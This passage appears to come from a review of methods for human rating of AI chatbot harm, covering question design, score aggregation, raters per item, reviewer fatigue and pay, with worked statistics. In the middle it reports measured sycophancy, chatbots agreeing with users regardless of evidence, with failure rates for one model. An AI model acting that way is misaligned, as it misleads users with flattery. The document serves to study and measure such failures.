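Pulipaka and colleagues note that raters who agreed on the score mostly cited the same rules. This is encouraging, but those conversations were probably also the clearest ones. The study suggests that a project with this problem should first define the boundary between a pass and a mild failure more precisely, because adding more rules would not settle where that boundary lies. The study also covers a narrower subject than harm in general, and raters may find it easier to name the rule that a threat or a bomb recipe breaks.

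Other attempts to split harm into aspects have also had mixed results. Ganguli and colleagues asked crowdworkers separately how harmful a reply was and how actionable it was, meaning how easily someone could use it, but the answers gave no clear signal. The crowdworkers may not have known enough to judge actionability, so both answers may have reflected how alarming the reply sounded.

*RTP-LX* (De Wynter, Watts and colleagues, 2024) compared holistic judgements of toxicity with judgements of subtler harms in 28 languages. Language models agreed poorly with people on overall toxicity, and they also had difficulty recognising bias and microaggressions. Because these results compare models with people, they are little evidence of how well people agree with one another on either kind of judgement.

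### Consistent answers to the wrong questions

Raters can agree perfectly and still give an invalid rating. If the questions cover only a fixed list of risks, raters may all correctly answer "no" to every question about an output whose harm is not on the list.

When red-teamers attacked Sparrow's general harm rule, at least 19 of 566 conversations (3.4%) exposed harms that none of the specific rules covered. (The Sparrow paper elsewhere gives the total as 540.) All of these harms involved misinformation or the disclosure of sensitive information. A project that used only the specific rules would have had higher agreement among raters but no record of these harms. Ji and colleagues also acknowledge that their 19 categories might not cover every harm.

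A specific question can also measure the wrong thing because of how it defines the harm. ELEPHANT, an earlier automated test of sycophancy, includes a check for whether a reply validates the user's feelings. Pulipaka and colleagues had a language model write 50 pairs of equally warm replies. In each pair, one reply reached the conclusion that the evidence supported and the other agreed with the user regardless. The check flagged 100% of the evidence-based replies and 96% of the sycophantic ones, because it detected the warmth that both shared. A different ELEPHANT check, for whether a reply accepts the user's view of the situation, flagged 10% and 88% respectively, so the right specific question did separate most of the pairs.

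Scoring dimensions separately can also reveal harms that a single score would hide. The same researchers told eight chatbots to prioritise accuracy and had a language model score the results. Gemini 3.8 Flash's failure rate for sycophancy fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, but its failure rate for responding to users' feelings rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have missed the second change. An equal average of the two rates would also have hidden it, because the average fell from about 35% to 25%.

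The overall question is sometimes ambiguous, and the obvious remedy is to split it. Some DICES raters, for instance, flagged safe replies because of what the user had said. Berlin and Swanda avoid this confusion by giving each category two labels, one for harmful intent and one for harmful content. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker and the chatbot refuses, the conversation has harmful intent but no harmful content. If a chatbot summarises an abusive forum thread for a user who meant no harm, the conversation has harmful content but no harmful intent. A company can use the content label to block harmful replies and the intent label to investigate people who misuse its system.

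### Combining the answers

A developer who asks about several risks usually still needs to make one decision. Three common ways to combine the answers are to count an output as harmful if any answer crosses a threshold, to keep only the worst score, and to take a weighted sum of the scores. These methods give different results when applied to Ana's and Ben's scores for the dangerous advice and the stereotype.

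| Way of combining the two harm scores | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful if either score is 3 or more | Yes | Yes |
| Worst score | 4 | 4 |
| Plain average | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% advice, 10% stereotype | 3.9 | 3.7 |

Each rater's answers are the same in every row, but the raters appear to agree completely under the first two methods and to differ by a full point under the third. A project can therefore raise its reported agreement just by changing the formula. Before comparing two agreement figures, a reader should check whether the researchers calculated them for each question or after combining the answers.

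Counting a reply as harmful if it breaks any rule suits rules that the developer never wants the system to break, but false alarms add up. If a rater wrongly answers "yes" to 2% of questions about harmless replies, and these mistakes are independent, the rater will flag 9.6% of harmless replies with five questions (1 − 0.98⁵) and about 32% with 19. Adding categories can therefore raise a chatbot's reported harm rate even if its replies stay the same, so two versions of a chatbot are comparable only if raters checked them against the same list.

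Using the worst score as the overall rating keeps a serious harm from being obscured by milder ones. Pulipaka and colleagues use a version of this method, scoring each conversation by its worst episode regardless of how many rules were broken. This avoids counting one failure several times when rules overlap, but a conversation with one mild insult gets the same score as one with twenty.

Averages have the opposite problem, because good scores on most questions can hide a bad score on one. Sparrow's developers combined rule scores in three ways. They used the highest chance of a violation when testing their detection program, the ordinary average when training the chatbot, and the geometric mean when choosing among draft replies. The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product, so one very low number pulls it down sharply. An invented comparison of two replies under four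 rules shows how much the choice of method matters.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of having followed each rule | 99%, 99%, 99%, 10% | 75%, 75%, 75%, 75% |
| Ordinary average | 77% | 75% |
| Geometric mean | 56% | 75% |
| Highest chance of having broken a rule | 90% | 25% |

Reply A is slightly better by the ordinary average, although it almost certainly broke a rule, but reply B is clearly better by the other two measures. The ordinary average also becomes less sensitive to each violation as the list of rules grows. With 23 rules, definitely breaking one lowers the average by only about four percentage points.

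A developer can use a weighted sum to count some harms more than others, but the choice of weights can determine which chatbot scores worse. Suppose one chatbot is mildly rude in 20% of its replies, while another gives dangerous advice in 2%. The rude chatbot scores worse if dangerous advice counts less than ten times as much as rudeness, and the other scores worse if it counts more than ten times as much. Collecting more ratings cannot show which weight is right.

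Overlapping categories further distort a weighted sum, because a fraud that raters mark as both economic crime and white-collar crime counts twice. Severity scales also have built-in weights. PKU-SafeRLHF defines "severe" harm as harm that targets groups and needs a national or international response, so advice that could kill one person is only "moderate". That may suit a government planning for disasters, but a company whose chatbot talks to people in distress would probably want a different scale.

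Helpfulness is harder to include in the sum because a high enough helpfulness score can offset the harm score of a dangerous answer. Dai and colleagues tested this when training their chatbots by subtracting a multiple of the harm score from the helpfulness score, trying seven multiples from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high multiples improved one quality at the expense of the other. Moderate ones still did worse than a method that set a limit on average harm and adjusted the multiple during training to stay within it. The experiment concerned training, but an evaluation can use the same idea by requiring a system to stay within a limit on harm before its helpfulness counts.

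### Which design suits which purpose

For release decisions about known, serious risks, the evidence favours a short list of separate yes/no questions, with a limit for each risk. The developer then doesn't have to weight the risks against each other and can see which limit the system exceeded. Because false alarms add up, a second person should review the outputs that raters flag. A sample of the outputs they pass should also be reviewed to find harms they missed.

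To find out whether a new version is better than the old one, raters can compare the two versions' replies twice, once for harm and once for helpfulness. Safe RLHF supports this split more directly than any other. A single preference makes sense when the developer wants to know which reply people would choose, but it is poor evidence of safety.

A developer who needs to know what to fix can first settle how severe the failure is, then ask raters for categories and a written reason. The categories should be few and clearly different, and raters should practise on examples that fit several of them. The developer should expect low agreement on broad or subtle categories and report agreement for each category separately, because a single average would hide the questions on which raters disagree.

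Searching for unknown harms requires an open question, such as "Is anything else about this reply harmful?", with space for an explanation. Raters should probably answer it before they see the list, since the list may narrow what they look for. If the same unlisted harm keeps appearing in the explanations, the organisers can add a specific question about it to the next round.

A project can also test its own questions before adopting them. It could give the same 200 outputs to two groups of similar raters, with one group answering a general question about harm and the other answering the specific ones. Experts would review the same outputs without seeing the raters' answers. Agreement within each group would show which type of question is more reliable, and the experts' findings would show which harms each group missed.

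## How many people should rate each output?

A developer who can pay for 1,000 ratings could have 1,000 outputs rated once each, or 100 outputs rated by ten people each. Most researchers settle for one to five raters per item, according to *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026).

How many people should rate each reply depends on what the developer wants to know. To estimate how often a chatbot's replies are harmful, it is usually better to rate more replies than to have more people rate each one. To find out how many people would object to a particular reply, the developer needs ten or more people to rate it. Several recent studies seem to contradict one another about this, mostly because they had different aims.

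### The simple case

Suppose raters answer yes or no, and the developer wants the harm rate, meaning the average share of raters who would flag an output. Chance can skew the estimate because the sampled outputs may be unusually harmful, and because the people who rate an output may be unusually strict about it.

Let *b* be the between-item variance, which measures how much the share of people who would flag an item varies across items. Let *w* be the within-item variance, which measures how much people's answers about the same item vary. An item that everyone flags adds nothing to *w*, and an item that splits raters evenly adds the most.

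If *K* people rate an item independently, their average differs from the item's true share with variance *w*/*K*. The item's true share differs from the overall harm rate with variance *b*. One item's average therefore has a variance of *b* + *w*/*K*, and averaging over *N* independent items divides this by *N*:

variance of the estimated harm rate = *b*/*N* + *w*/(*NK*).

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical size of the estimate's random error. The table shows four ways to allocate 1,000 ratings if *b* is 0.15 and *w* is 0.10.

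| Items | Ratings per item | *b*/*N* | *w*/(*NK*) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.00015 | 0.00010 | 1.6 points |
| 500 | 2 | 0.00030 | 0.00010 | 2.0 points |
| 200 | 5 | 0.00075 | 0.00010 | 2.9 points |
| 100 | 10 | 0.00150 | 0.00010 | 4.0 points |

The rater term is the same in every row because *NK* is always 1,000. Only the item term changes, and it is smallest when every rating goes to a new item. The 95% margin of error is about 3 points with single ratings and 8 points with ten ratings per item. With ten ratings per item, a developer would need 640 items and 6,400 ratings to match the precision of 1,000 single ratings.

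The formula also has a useful link to kappa. For yes/no answers, *b* and *w* add up to *m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the harm rate, so the example describes a harm rate of 50%. The ratio *b*/(*b* + *w*), here 0.6, is what Fleiss's kappa would be in a large sample. Substituting it gives

variance = *m*(1 − *m*)/*N* × [κ + (1 − κ)/*K*].

If raters always agree (κ = 1), a second rating of the same item adds no information. If they agree no more than chance would produce (κ = 0), only the total number of ratings matters, so rating an item again is as useful as rating a new one. Between these values, rating a new item is always more useful.

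*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer et al., 2026) proves the same result for average scores in general. Two ratings of one item both reflect how hard that item is, so the second partly repeats the first. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports a similar effect in tests without human raters. With the total number of calls to a language model fixed, moving calls from exact repeats to new multiple-choice questions and new wordings roughly halved the error.

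### What the formula leaves out

The formula's most serious flaw is that it doesn't account for people usually rating many items each. A strict rater is strict on all of them, so these errors don't average out as the number of items grows.

Suppose raters' personal flag rates have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, which is a variance of 0.01. This accounts for part of the within-item variance of 0.10 and leaves 0.09 for everything else. If *R* raters share the work equally, the variance becomes

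0.15/*N* + 0.01/*R* + 0.09/(*NK*).

With 1,000 items rated once each by 1,000 different people, the standard error is still 1.6 points. With 50 raters it is 2.1 points, and with five it is 4.7. If those five people rated 10,000 items instead, it would only fall to 4.5 points. A developer with so few raters would therefore reduce the error much more by recruiting additional raters than by collecting more ratings from the same people.

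Survey researchers express this kind of loss as an effective sample size, an idea that *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) traces to Leslie Kish's work in 1965. If each person rates *n* items and two ratings by the same person have a correlation of ρ, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. With five raters, *n* is 200 and ρ is 0.01/0.25, or 0.04, so the factor is about 9, and the 1,000 ratings are equivalent to about 112 independent ones.

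The formula also treats the average answer as the truth, which is a bad assumption for rare harms. In the earlier example, raters who caught 80% of harmful outputs but wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones turned a true rate of 1% into a reported 5.75%. One remedy is to send only the flagged outputs to two more people and keep a flag if at least one of them agrees. Out of 1,000 outputs, about 58 would need the extra check, which adds only about 115 ratings. The reported rate would fall to about 1.25% if the raters' mistakes were independent, but a harmless reply that sounds alarming to everyone would still count as harmful.

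Finally, the formula counts only the cost of ratings. If a red-teamer spends ten minutes producing a conversation that takes a minute to judge, new items are expensive. When an item costs *a* to produce and *c* per rating, the most precise design for a given budget has

*K* = √((*a*/*c*) × (*w*/*b*)).

With *a*/*c* = 10 and the variances above, the result is about 2.6, so two or three ratings per conversation would be sensible. For existing conversations, such as logs of ordinary use, *a* is close to zero and one rating each is best.

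### Studies that favour single ratings

Developers often want to compare two systems rather than estimate a rate. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied how to compare two programs that sort items into two classes, such as harmful and harmless. In their setup, people label a set of test items, a majority vote settles each item's label, and the program that matches more of these labels wins. Dorner and Hardt proved that, for a large enough labeling budget, the better program is most likely to win when each item has only one label.

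This is because a majority vote improves the labels too little to justify the extra ratings. If each label has an 80% chance of being right, labeling errors shrink the measured gap between the programs to 60% of its true size on average (2 × 0.8 − 1). A majority of three is right 89.6% of the time, which preserves 79% of the gap, an improvement of about a third. Spending the same ratings on three times as many items instead reduces the random error by a factor of √3, which makes the gap 73% larger relative to that error.

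The proof covers large budgets. For smaller budgets, Dorner and Hardt checked nearly five billion combinations of settings and found no exception. Their result can fail if items are costly to obtain or if labelling errors systematically favour the worse program. Such errors could occur if a harm filter reacts to alarming words, as many raters do.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion from real ratings of machine translation. Professional translators marked errors in translations of 181 documents by 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese systems. Three translators rated each translation, producing nearly 140,000 ratings of short passages. The researchers repeatedly drew smaller studies from these ratings and checked whether every system that scored significantly better than another in one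 study also scored better than it in a second study.

Studies in which one person rated each translation were consistently more stable than studies with two raters per translation and half as many documents. Rankings in English–German were also about twice as stable when the same person rated every system's translation of a document as when the organisers assigned translations freely. If one person rates every system, a harsh rater lowers all the scores, so the comparison stays fair.

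Applying this to harm calls for caution. The raters were experts using a detailed guide, and crowdworkers judging a vague question may disagree more. Each translation had only three ratings, so the researchers could compare one rating with two but not with ten. They also studied only rankings, and ratings could rank the systems consistently while being wrong about every system's absolute quality.

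### Studies that favour many ratings

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) recommends many more ratings per item. It also compares two models, but these models give ratings themselves, as an automated harm judge does, and are compared on how well they reproduce people's answers.

The researchers couldn't afford to collect enough ratings to test every design, so they built a simulator and fitted it to existing data. The data came from DICES, a collection of social media comments rated for toxicity, a set of items that people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness, and two sets of answers about job-related tweets. The simulation has four steps:

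- For each of *N* items, the simulator draws the probability of each possible answer, such as 80% "safe" and 20% "unsafe".
- It draws *K* human ratings with those probabilities, and *K* answers from model A with the same probabilities. Model A is therefore a perfect imitation of the human raters.
- It draws *K* answers from model B, whose probabilities it has partly replaced with random ones. A setting called ε controls how large that part is.
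- It scores both models against the human ratings and checks whether A's lead is larger than chance would usually produce.

Since A really is better, a good design should detect its lead. Pandita and colleagues tried totals from 100 to 50,000 ratings and from 1 to 500 ratings per item. The table gives the smallest total that reached statistical significance (p ≤ 0.05) when ε was 0.3, and the number of ratings per item that worked best with that total.

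| Dataset | Matching the majority answer: total, per item | Matching the spread of answers: total, per item |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500, 1 | 1,000, 120 |
| DICES | 1,000, 1 | 500, 80 |
| Offensiveness | 2,500, 2 | 1,000, 140 |
| Jobs, question 1 | 250, 1 | 250, 40 |
| Jobs, question 3 | 500, 100 | 250, 240 |

The researchers conclude that more than ten ratings per item are usually best, but this is true mainly of measures that use the whole spread of answers. When the models only had to match the majority, one or two ratings per item were best for four of the five datasets. The researchers also conclude that, for every dataset, 1,000 ratings in total or fewer can be enough on at least one measure.

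A hypothetical item shows why the choice of measure matters. Suppose 80% of people would call a reply safe, and model A would say "safe" 80% of the time. Model B answers like A 70% of the time and flips a coin the other 30%, so it says "safe" 71% of the time (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50%). A single answer from A matches a single human rating 68% of the time, compared with 63% for B. With a hundred answers from each, the majority is "safe" for A, B and the people, so comparing majorities doesn't distinguish the models. If the developer compares the percentages of "safe" answers instead, a hundred answers are enough to see that B is nine points below the people.

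With 80 ratings per item, the table's total of 500 ratings covers only six DICES conversations, and with 240 per item, the total of 250 for the last dataset covers a single tweet. So few items can be enough in the simulation because model B is a bit worse on nearly all of them. A real harm judge may be excellent on threats and poor on medical advice, and six conversations would probably not reveal this.

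The best number of ratings per item also depends on the statistic. For the same total numbers of ratings, the confidence interval for matching the spread of answers was narrowest with one to eight ratings per item, rather than 40 to 240. A developer who wants to estimate the size of a difference, not just detect one, would therefore choose a different design based on the same simulations.

Three of the same researchers, Homan, Korn and Welty, had arrived at much larger totals in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024). They treated ratings as points on a scale and measured how far each model's average answer was from the human average. They found that 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters each, or 25,000 ratings in total. In the published version, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026) concluded that even five to ten ratings per item are too few for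 many common measures.

These totals depend heavily on how similar the two models are. In this simulator, ε is the maximum error in model B's average answer on any item. The table shows the smallest total that reached significance for four of the seven datasets.

| Dataset | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 500 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Offensive tweets | 2,500 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
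| Abuse of chatbots | 2,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Hate speech | 200 | 4,000 | 20,000 |

In simple cases, detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many ratings, because random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size. The last two columns roughly follow this rule. Any recommended total number of ratings is therefore incomplete without the size of the difference it can detect.

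### Why the recommendations differ

Dorner and Hardt judged programs by how often they matched a single correct label. Riley and colleagues ranked systems by their average score. Both measures are averages over many items, so the errors on individual items can be large as long as they cancel out.

The simulator studies mostly scored models by how closely they matched people's average answer, or the full spread of answers, on each item. With these scores, rating errors don't cancel out across items. If 20% of people would flag a reply, one rater's answer suggests either 0% or 100%, both far off, so even a model that imitated the raters perfectly would score poorly. Adding items gives a more precise average of the distance between the model's answers and the raters', but that distance is only meaningful with more ratings per item.

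Homan and colleagues describe a measure that can need fewer ratings per item. A developer counts the items on which each model came closer to the human average, instead of averaging the distances. If model A's error on an item is 0.10 and model B's is 0.12, A wins that item, and it still wins if new ratings change its error to 0.11. At ε = 0.2, this measure needed fewer ratings per item than average distance for five of the seven datasets, and the same number for the other two. For toxic comments, the best number of ratings per item fell from 50 to 5. However, the measure often needed more ratings in total, because counting wins discards the size of each win.

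Much of the remaining gap between 1,000 and 25,000 ratings is explained by how similar the compared models are. The smaller totals in *Forest vs Tree* come from a comparison in which nearly a third of model B's behaviour was random. Two good harm judges that a developer was choosing between would probably differ much less. But ε means different things in the two simulators, so 0.2 in one does not correspond to 0.2 in the other.

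### Tracking raters across items

Both simulators drew new, independent raters for every item, so they left out shared bias. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) included it by resampling real ratings from datasets that record who gave each one. For each simulated study, they drew at random from the real items and raters, with repeats allowed.

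Every rater in DICES rated all 350 conversations, so the researchers could either draw raters separately for each conversation, which keeps the same people's habits from affecting every conversation, or use one panel for all of them. In the toxic comments dataset, the same few people rated all 20 comments in a batch, so the researchers kept each batch together. The table compares the results when ε, here the share of model B's answers that are random, was 0.3.

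| Dataset and measure | New raters for each item: total, per item | Same raters across items: total, per item |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, majority answer | 5,000, 40 | 5,000, 40 |
| DICES, spread of answers | 1,000, 40 | 1,000, 100 |
| Toxic comments, majority answer | 500, 1 | 2,500, 1 |
| Toxic comments, spread of answers | 500, 9 | 1,000, 20 |

Keeping raters together never reduced the necessary total, and in one row the total rose fivefold. The DICES totals did not change, but the evidence became weaker. For the majority answer, the p-value rose from 0.019 to 0.045, just below the usual cutoff of 0.05. A researcher who ignored the shared raters would have been too confident in the result.

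Tracking raters also raised the number of ratings per item that best matched the spread of answers, probably because a larger panel dilutes any one person's habits. But each toxic comment had only five real raters, so a simulated panel of 20 mostly repeats the same people. When the researchers cut DICES down to five raters, the results were similar to those for the toxic comments.

The new method also changed results unrelated to shared raters. In *Forest vs Tree*, the best design for matching the majority answer in DICES was 1,000 ratings with one per item. With the new method, it was 5,000 ratings with 40 per item, even when the simulation drew new raters for each conversation. The dataset and the value of ε were the same, but the researchers resampled real answers instead of fitting a formula to them. The numbers are therefore rough guides at best. Pandita and Homan (2026), in *Toward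 a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation*, plan to collect new ratings to test the simulator's predictions.

### Choosing a design

To estimate a harm rate, a developer should draw items at random, have each one rated once and spread the work over as many suitable raters as possible. Each rater should get a random share of the items, because otherwise the developer can't tell a strict rater from one who received worse outputs. Some second ratings are still worth paying for, because agreement between raters can't be measured without them. A developer with 1,000 ratings could have 900 items rated once and 100 of those rated again by someone else. In the first example, this raises the standard error only from 1.6 to about 1.7 points. If the harm is rare, the flagged items need the extra check described earlier.

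To compare two chatbots, the developer should give both the same prompts and have one person rate both replies to each prompt, without knowing which chatbot wrote which. Zouhar and colleagues prove that using the same items gives the most precise comparison, since a difficult prompt affects both scores. Suppose each chatbot answers 500 prompts, *b* is 0.15 and *w* is 0.10, and the differences between items come entirely from the prompts. The standard error of the difference is then 3.2 points if the chatbots get different prompts and 2.0 points if they get the same ones. Having one person rate both replies also cancels out that rater's general strictness.

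The number of prompts should then depend on the smallest difference that would change the developer's decision. Under the same assumptions, about 630 prompts give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in harm rates at the usual 5% significance level. A difference of 2.5 points would take about 2,500 prompts. If there are many candidate versions, the developer can stop rating the clearly worse ones early and use the remaining ratings on the others. The prompts should then be in random order, because if the hardest ones come first, the versions dropped early will look worse than they are.

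When comparing two automated judges against human raters, a good default is one human rating per item, across many items, if the judges only have to reproduce the majority's verdict. If they also have to predict how many people would object, each item needs more than ten ratings, and there should still be enough items to cover every kind of harm the judges will have to assess.

A developer who wants to describe disagreement first has to decide whether to measure it on average or for each item. Two ratings per item are enough to estimate the average. In the first example, two raters would give different answers about 20% of the time (2 × *w*), and the developer could estimate this rate well from many items with two ratings each.

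Finding out which outputs divide people takes many more ratings. Suppose a developer wants to distinguish replies that 10% of people would object to from replies that 40% would. With three raters, 22% of the more objectionable replies would get no flags (0.6³). With 20 raters, the developer could classify replies with five or more flags as the more objectionable kind and would misclassify about 5% of each kind. A developer who wants to compare two groups' views of the same reply needs about 20 raters from each group.

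Few projects can afford a large panel for every output. A developer could have everything rated once or twice, then send a smaller set to the panel. A random set shows how common serious disagreement is. Outputs chosen because the first raters disagreed, or because the possible harm is severe, are more useful for revising the policy, but they would exaggerate how divided people are about the chatbot's ordinary replies.

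## How does workload affect what reviewers cover and catch?

Suppose a team of reviewers has 100 hours and needs three minutes to read and judge each item. The team can review 2,000 items once or 667 items three times. Suppose also that one output in 1,000 is harmful, and that each reviewer independently notices 70% of harmful outputs.

With single review, the chance that an output is harmful and its reviewer notices is 0.07% (0.001 × 0.7), so the chance of catching at least one harmful output is about 75% (1 − 0.9993²⁰⁰⁰). With triple review, if one flag is enough, reviewers catch 97.3% of the harmful outputs they read (1 − 0.3³), but the chance of catching at least one falls to 48% because they cover only 667 outputs instead of 2,000. A sample of 667 has a 51% chance of containing no harmful output, so even perfect reviewers would have only a 49% chance of catching one.

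If reviewers find no harm in *n* items and never miss any, the upper bound on the true rate of harm is 3/*n*, which is 0.15% for 2,000 items reviewed once and 0.45% for 667 items reviewed three times. If reviewers miss some harms, dividing the bound by their catch rate raises it to 0.21% for single review and 0.46% for triple review. Single review still gives the tighter bound, but only if the developer knows the catch rate.

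Single review also produces false alarms that someone has to check. If reviewers wrongly flag 5% of harmless outputs, they will flag about 100 of the 2,000, and rechecking those takes another five hours.

Extra questions use up time too. Suppose reading an item takes two minutes and each question about it takes 20 seconds.

| Questions per item | Time per item | Items in 100 hours | Chance of catching a 1-in-1,000 harm |
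|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 min 20 s | 2,571 | 83% |
| 3 | 3 min | 2,000 | 75% |
| 12 | 6 min | 1,000 | 50% |
| 19 | 8 min 20 s | 720 | 40% |

The table assumes that reviewers catch 70% of harms no matter how many questions they answer. Specific questions may well help them notice more, but they can't help enough in this example, because even reviewers who caught everything would have only a 63% chance of finding the harm in 1,000 items.

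By the same arithmetic, rushing can help reviewers find more rare harms. At 90 seconds per item, they cover 4,000 items and find more than before as long as their catch rate stays above 35%. But hurried reviewers may miss almost all harms of one kind. If careful reviewers catch 60% of subtle harms and hurried ones catch 5%, and one output in 1,000 has such a harm, the careful team can expect to find 1.2 cases and the hurried team 0.2. Rushing also makes little sense for red-teamers' conversations, which are expensive to produce and each need a correct verdict.

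### Fatigue and repetition

Few studies have directly measured fatigue among people who rate AI outputs for harm, so most of the evidence comes from related kinds of work.

The annotators of *BanglaMemeX* (2026), a collection of 3,000 Bangla memes, worked in blocks of 45 to 50 minutes with compulsory breaks of 10 to 15 minutes. Each session lasted six to seven hours, with a soft limit of 40 to 50 memes. The organisers chose this limit because annotators in a trial phase reported paying less attention and having more trouble judging sarcasm and offensiveness once they passed it. At about seven memes an hour, 100 hours would cover only 700. However, the limit is based on annotators' own reports, and tired people don't always notice that their judgement has got worse.

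Better measurements come from a project on sentiment, which is unrelated to safety. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language, with one of five labels such as "positive" or "neutral". Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 to 0.60 in the seventh. With the version of kappa they used, these values mean that pairs of students agreed on about 94% of tweets at the start and 68% at the end. The decline was not visible in the overall kappa of 0.76, which looked healthy.

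The researchers suspected that two of the students had begun labeling automatically, because they increasingly gave the same label several times in a row. Their average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a careful annotator who saw the tweets in random order would average runs of about 1.6, given how common each label was.

Agreement was most closely related to timing. Kappa was 0.98 for the 901 tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of one another and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. But the long gaps came mostly in the later batches, when the students were also busy with tests and assignments, so their other work may explain both the gaps and the lower agreement. The software hid the students' labels from one another, but since they labelled so many tweets at nearly the same time, they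 were probably working side by side and could easily have talked.

The students' speed was a poor guide to the quality of their work. They sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement held steady, and agreement dropped most after their speed had levelled off.

A safety project could run a similar check by reporting agreement for each week and showing raters some first-week items again in the last week. If agreement has fallen on the repeated items too, harder material can't explain the drop.

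The previous item can also affect a rating. In 2017, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found such effects in three crowdsourced datasets. After giving a label, people could become more or less likely to give it again, and a poor item could raise or lower the score of the next one. A mildly rude reply might therefore look harmless after a death threat. If every rater sees the items in the same order, they may all make the same mistake, and adding raters won't correct it. Giving each rater a different random order turns this shared bias into noise that partly averages out.

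### Looking for something rare

Psychologists have studied rare targets for much longer. In 1948, Norman Mackworth reported that people watching a clock hand for occasional double-length jumps missed more of them after the first half hour. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in 100 did.

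Reading a conversation is different from scanning an image, so these figures may not carry over to harm ratings. But they are a good reason to distrust a catch rate measured on a training set in which half the items are harmful. A reviewer who catches 93% of harms there may do much worse with ordinary chat logs, where almost every conversation is safe.

Developers can measure the catch rate during the real work by planting items they already know to be harmful. If 100 of the 2,000 items are plants and reviewers flag 70 of them, the estimated catch rate is 70%, give or take nine percentage points. Reviewing 1,900 real items instead of 2,000 lowers the chance of catching the 1-in-1,000 harm only from 75% to 74%. Plants may also keep reviewers more alert by giving them something to find, though this is less certain. The plants need to be about as subtle as the harms the developer is worried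 about, because reviewers who catch every bomb recipe may still miss bad medical advice.

### When a flag means extra work

Many review forms ask for a category, a severity score and a written reason when a reviewer flags an output, but passing it takes one click. This gives a tired reviewer a reason to pass borderline cases.

An experiment on a different task suggests the effect is real but modest. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check whether an AI had correctly copied greenhouse gas figures from company reports, though the researchers had written the AI's answers themselves. Half the participants, chosen at random, had to type the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They flagged fewer figures and missed more errors than the others, but rejected fewer correct figures. They were 68% accurate, compared with 66% for the other half,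 but this difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

That trade may be less fair for safety reviews than it seems. More than half of the figures that counted towards the results were wrong, whereas harmful outputs are usually much rarer. When harms are rare, reviewers can miss them and still have high accuracy. A reviewer who passes all of 1,000 outputs, one of which is harmful, is 99.9% accurate but misses the only harmful output.

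A developer could even out the work by also asking reviewers to give a reason for a random 10% of the outputs they pass. If each reason takes a minute to write, this would add a little over three hours to a review of 2,000 items. It would also produce explanations of why reviewers considered an output safe, which few projects collect.

Question layout also matters in safety work. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) compared five ways of asking people whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language. One version put both options on a single screen, while others used separate screens, reversed the order, or had people judge all their tweets for hate speech before judging any for offensiveness. The share of tweets given each label varied across versions, even though the tweets were the same. If a developer redesigns a form halfway through a project, the measured harm rate may therefore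 change even when the chatbot hasn't.

### Time targets and pay

The most detailed figures on time pressure come from organisations that campaign for better working conditions. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (Alphabet Workers Union, 2025) reports a survey of 160 US data workers, 15 of whom also gave interviews. The union, which organises workers at Google's parent company and its contractors, produced it with the advocacy group TechEquity and the Communications Workers of America. They recruited participants through social media and workers' networks, so unhappy workers may be over-represented. The sample also covers many jobs besides safety rating, including search evaluation and writing. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate for all raters, but the interviews explain in detail how pay rules change people's work.

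About 69% of respondents had an estimated time for each task, and more than half of these thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% sometimes skipped tasks or passed them to someone else because they didn't have enough time, and 33% did so frequently every week.

If reviewers skip long items, and long items are more likely to be harmful, the measured harm rate will be too low. Suppose 400 of 2,000 conversations are long and 4% of those are harmful, compared with 0.5% of the short ones. The true harm rate is 1.2%. If reviewers skip half of the long conversations, the harm rate among the conversations they review is 0.9%, even if every verdict is correct. The developer should record which items people skip and have someone review a sample of them with no time limit.

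One worker at Telus, a contractor that rates content for Google, said they had five minutes to check a video that could be hours long and were not paid for extra time. At $14 an hour, a rater who spends ten minutes on a five-minute task effectively earns $7 an hour. Careful raters therefore earn less per hour than careless ones unless someone checks their work.

A red-teamer who had worked for the platform Outlier described a harsher rule, under which anyone who failed to "break" the AI within a task's two-hour limit earned nothing. A red-teamer with a 50% chance of success on a difficult harm can then expect half the pay of someone who always succeeds on an easy one. This gives red-teamers a reason to choose easy harms, reuse a template (as some of Anthropic's crowdworkers did), or report a doubtful reply as a success. If the platform also discards expired tasks, 60 successes and 40 expired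 attempts would be recorded as a 100% attack success rate instead of 60%. Paying for time and giving credit for well-documented failures would avoid most of these problems.

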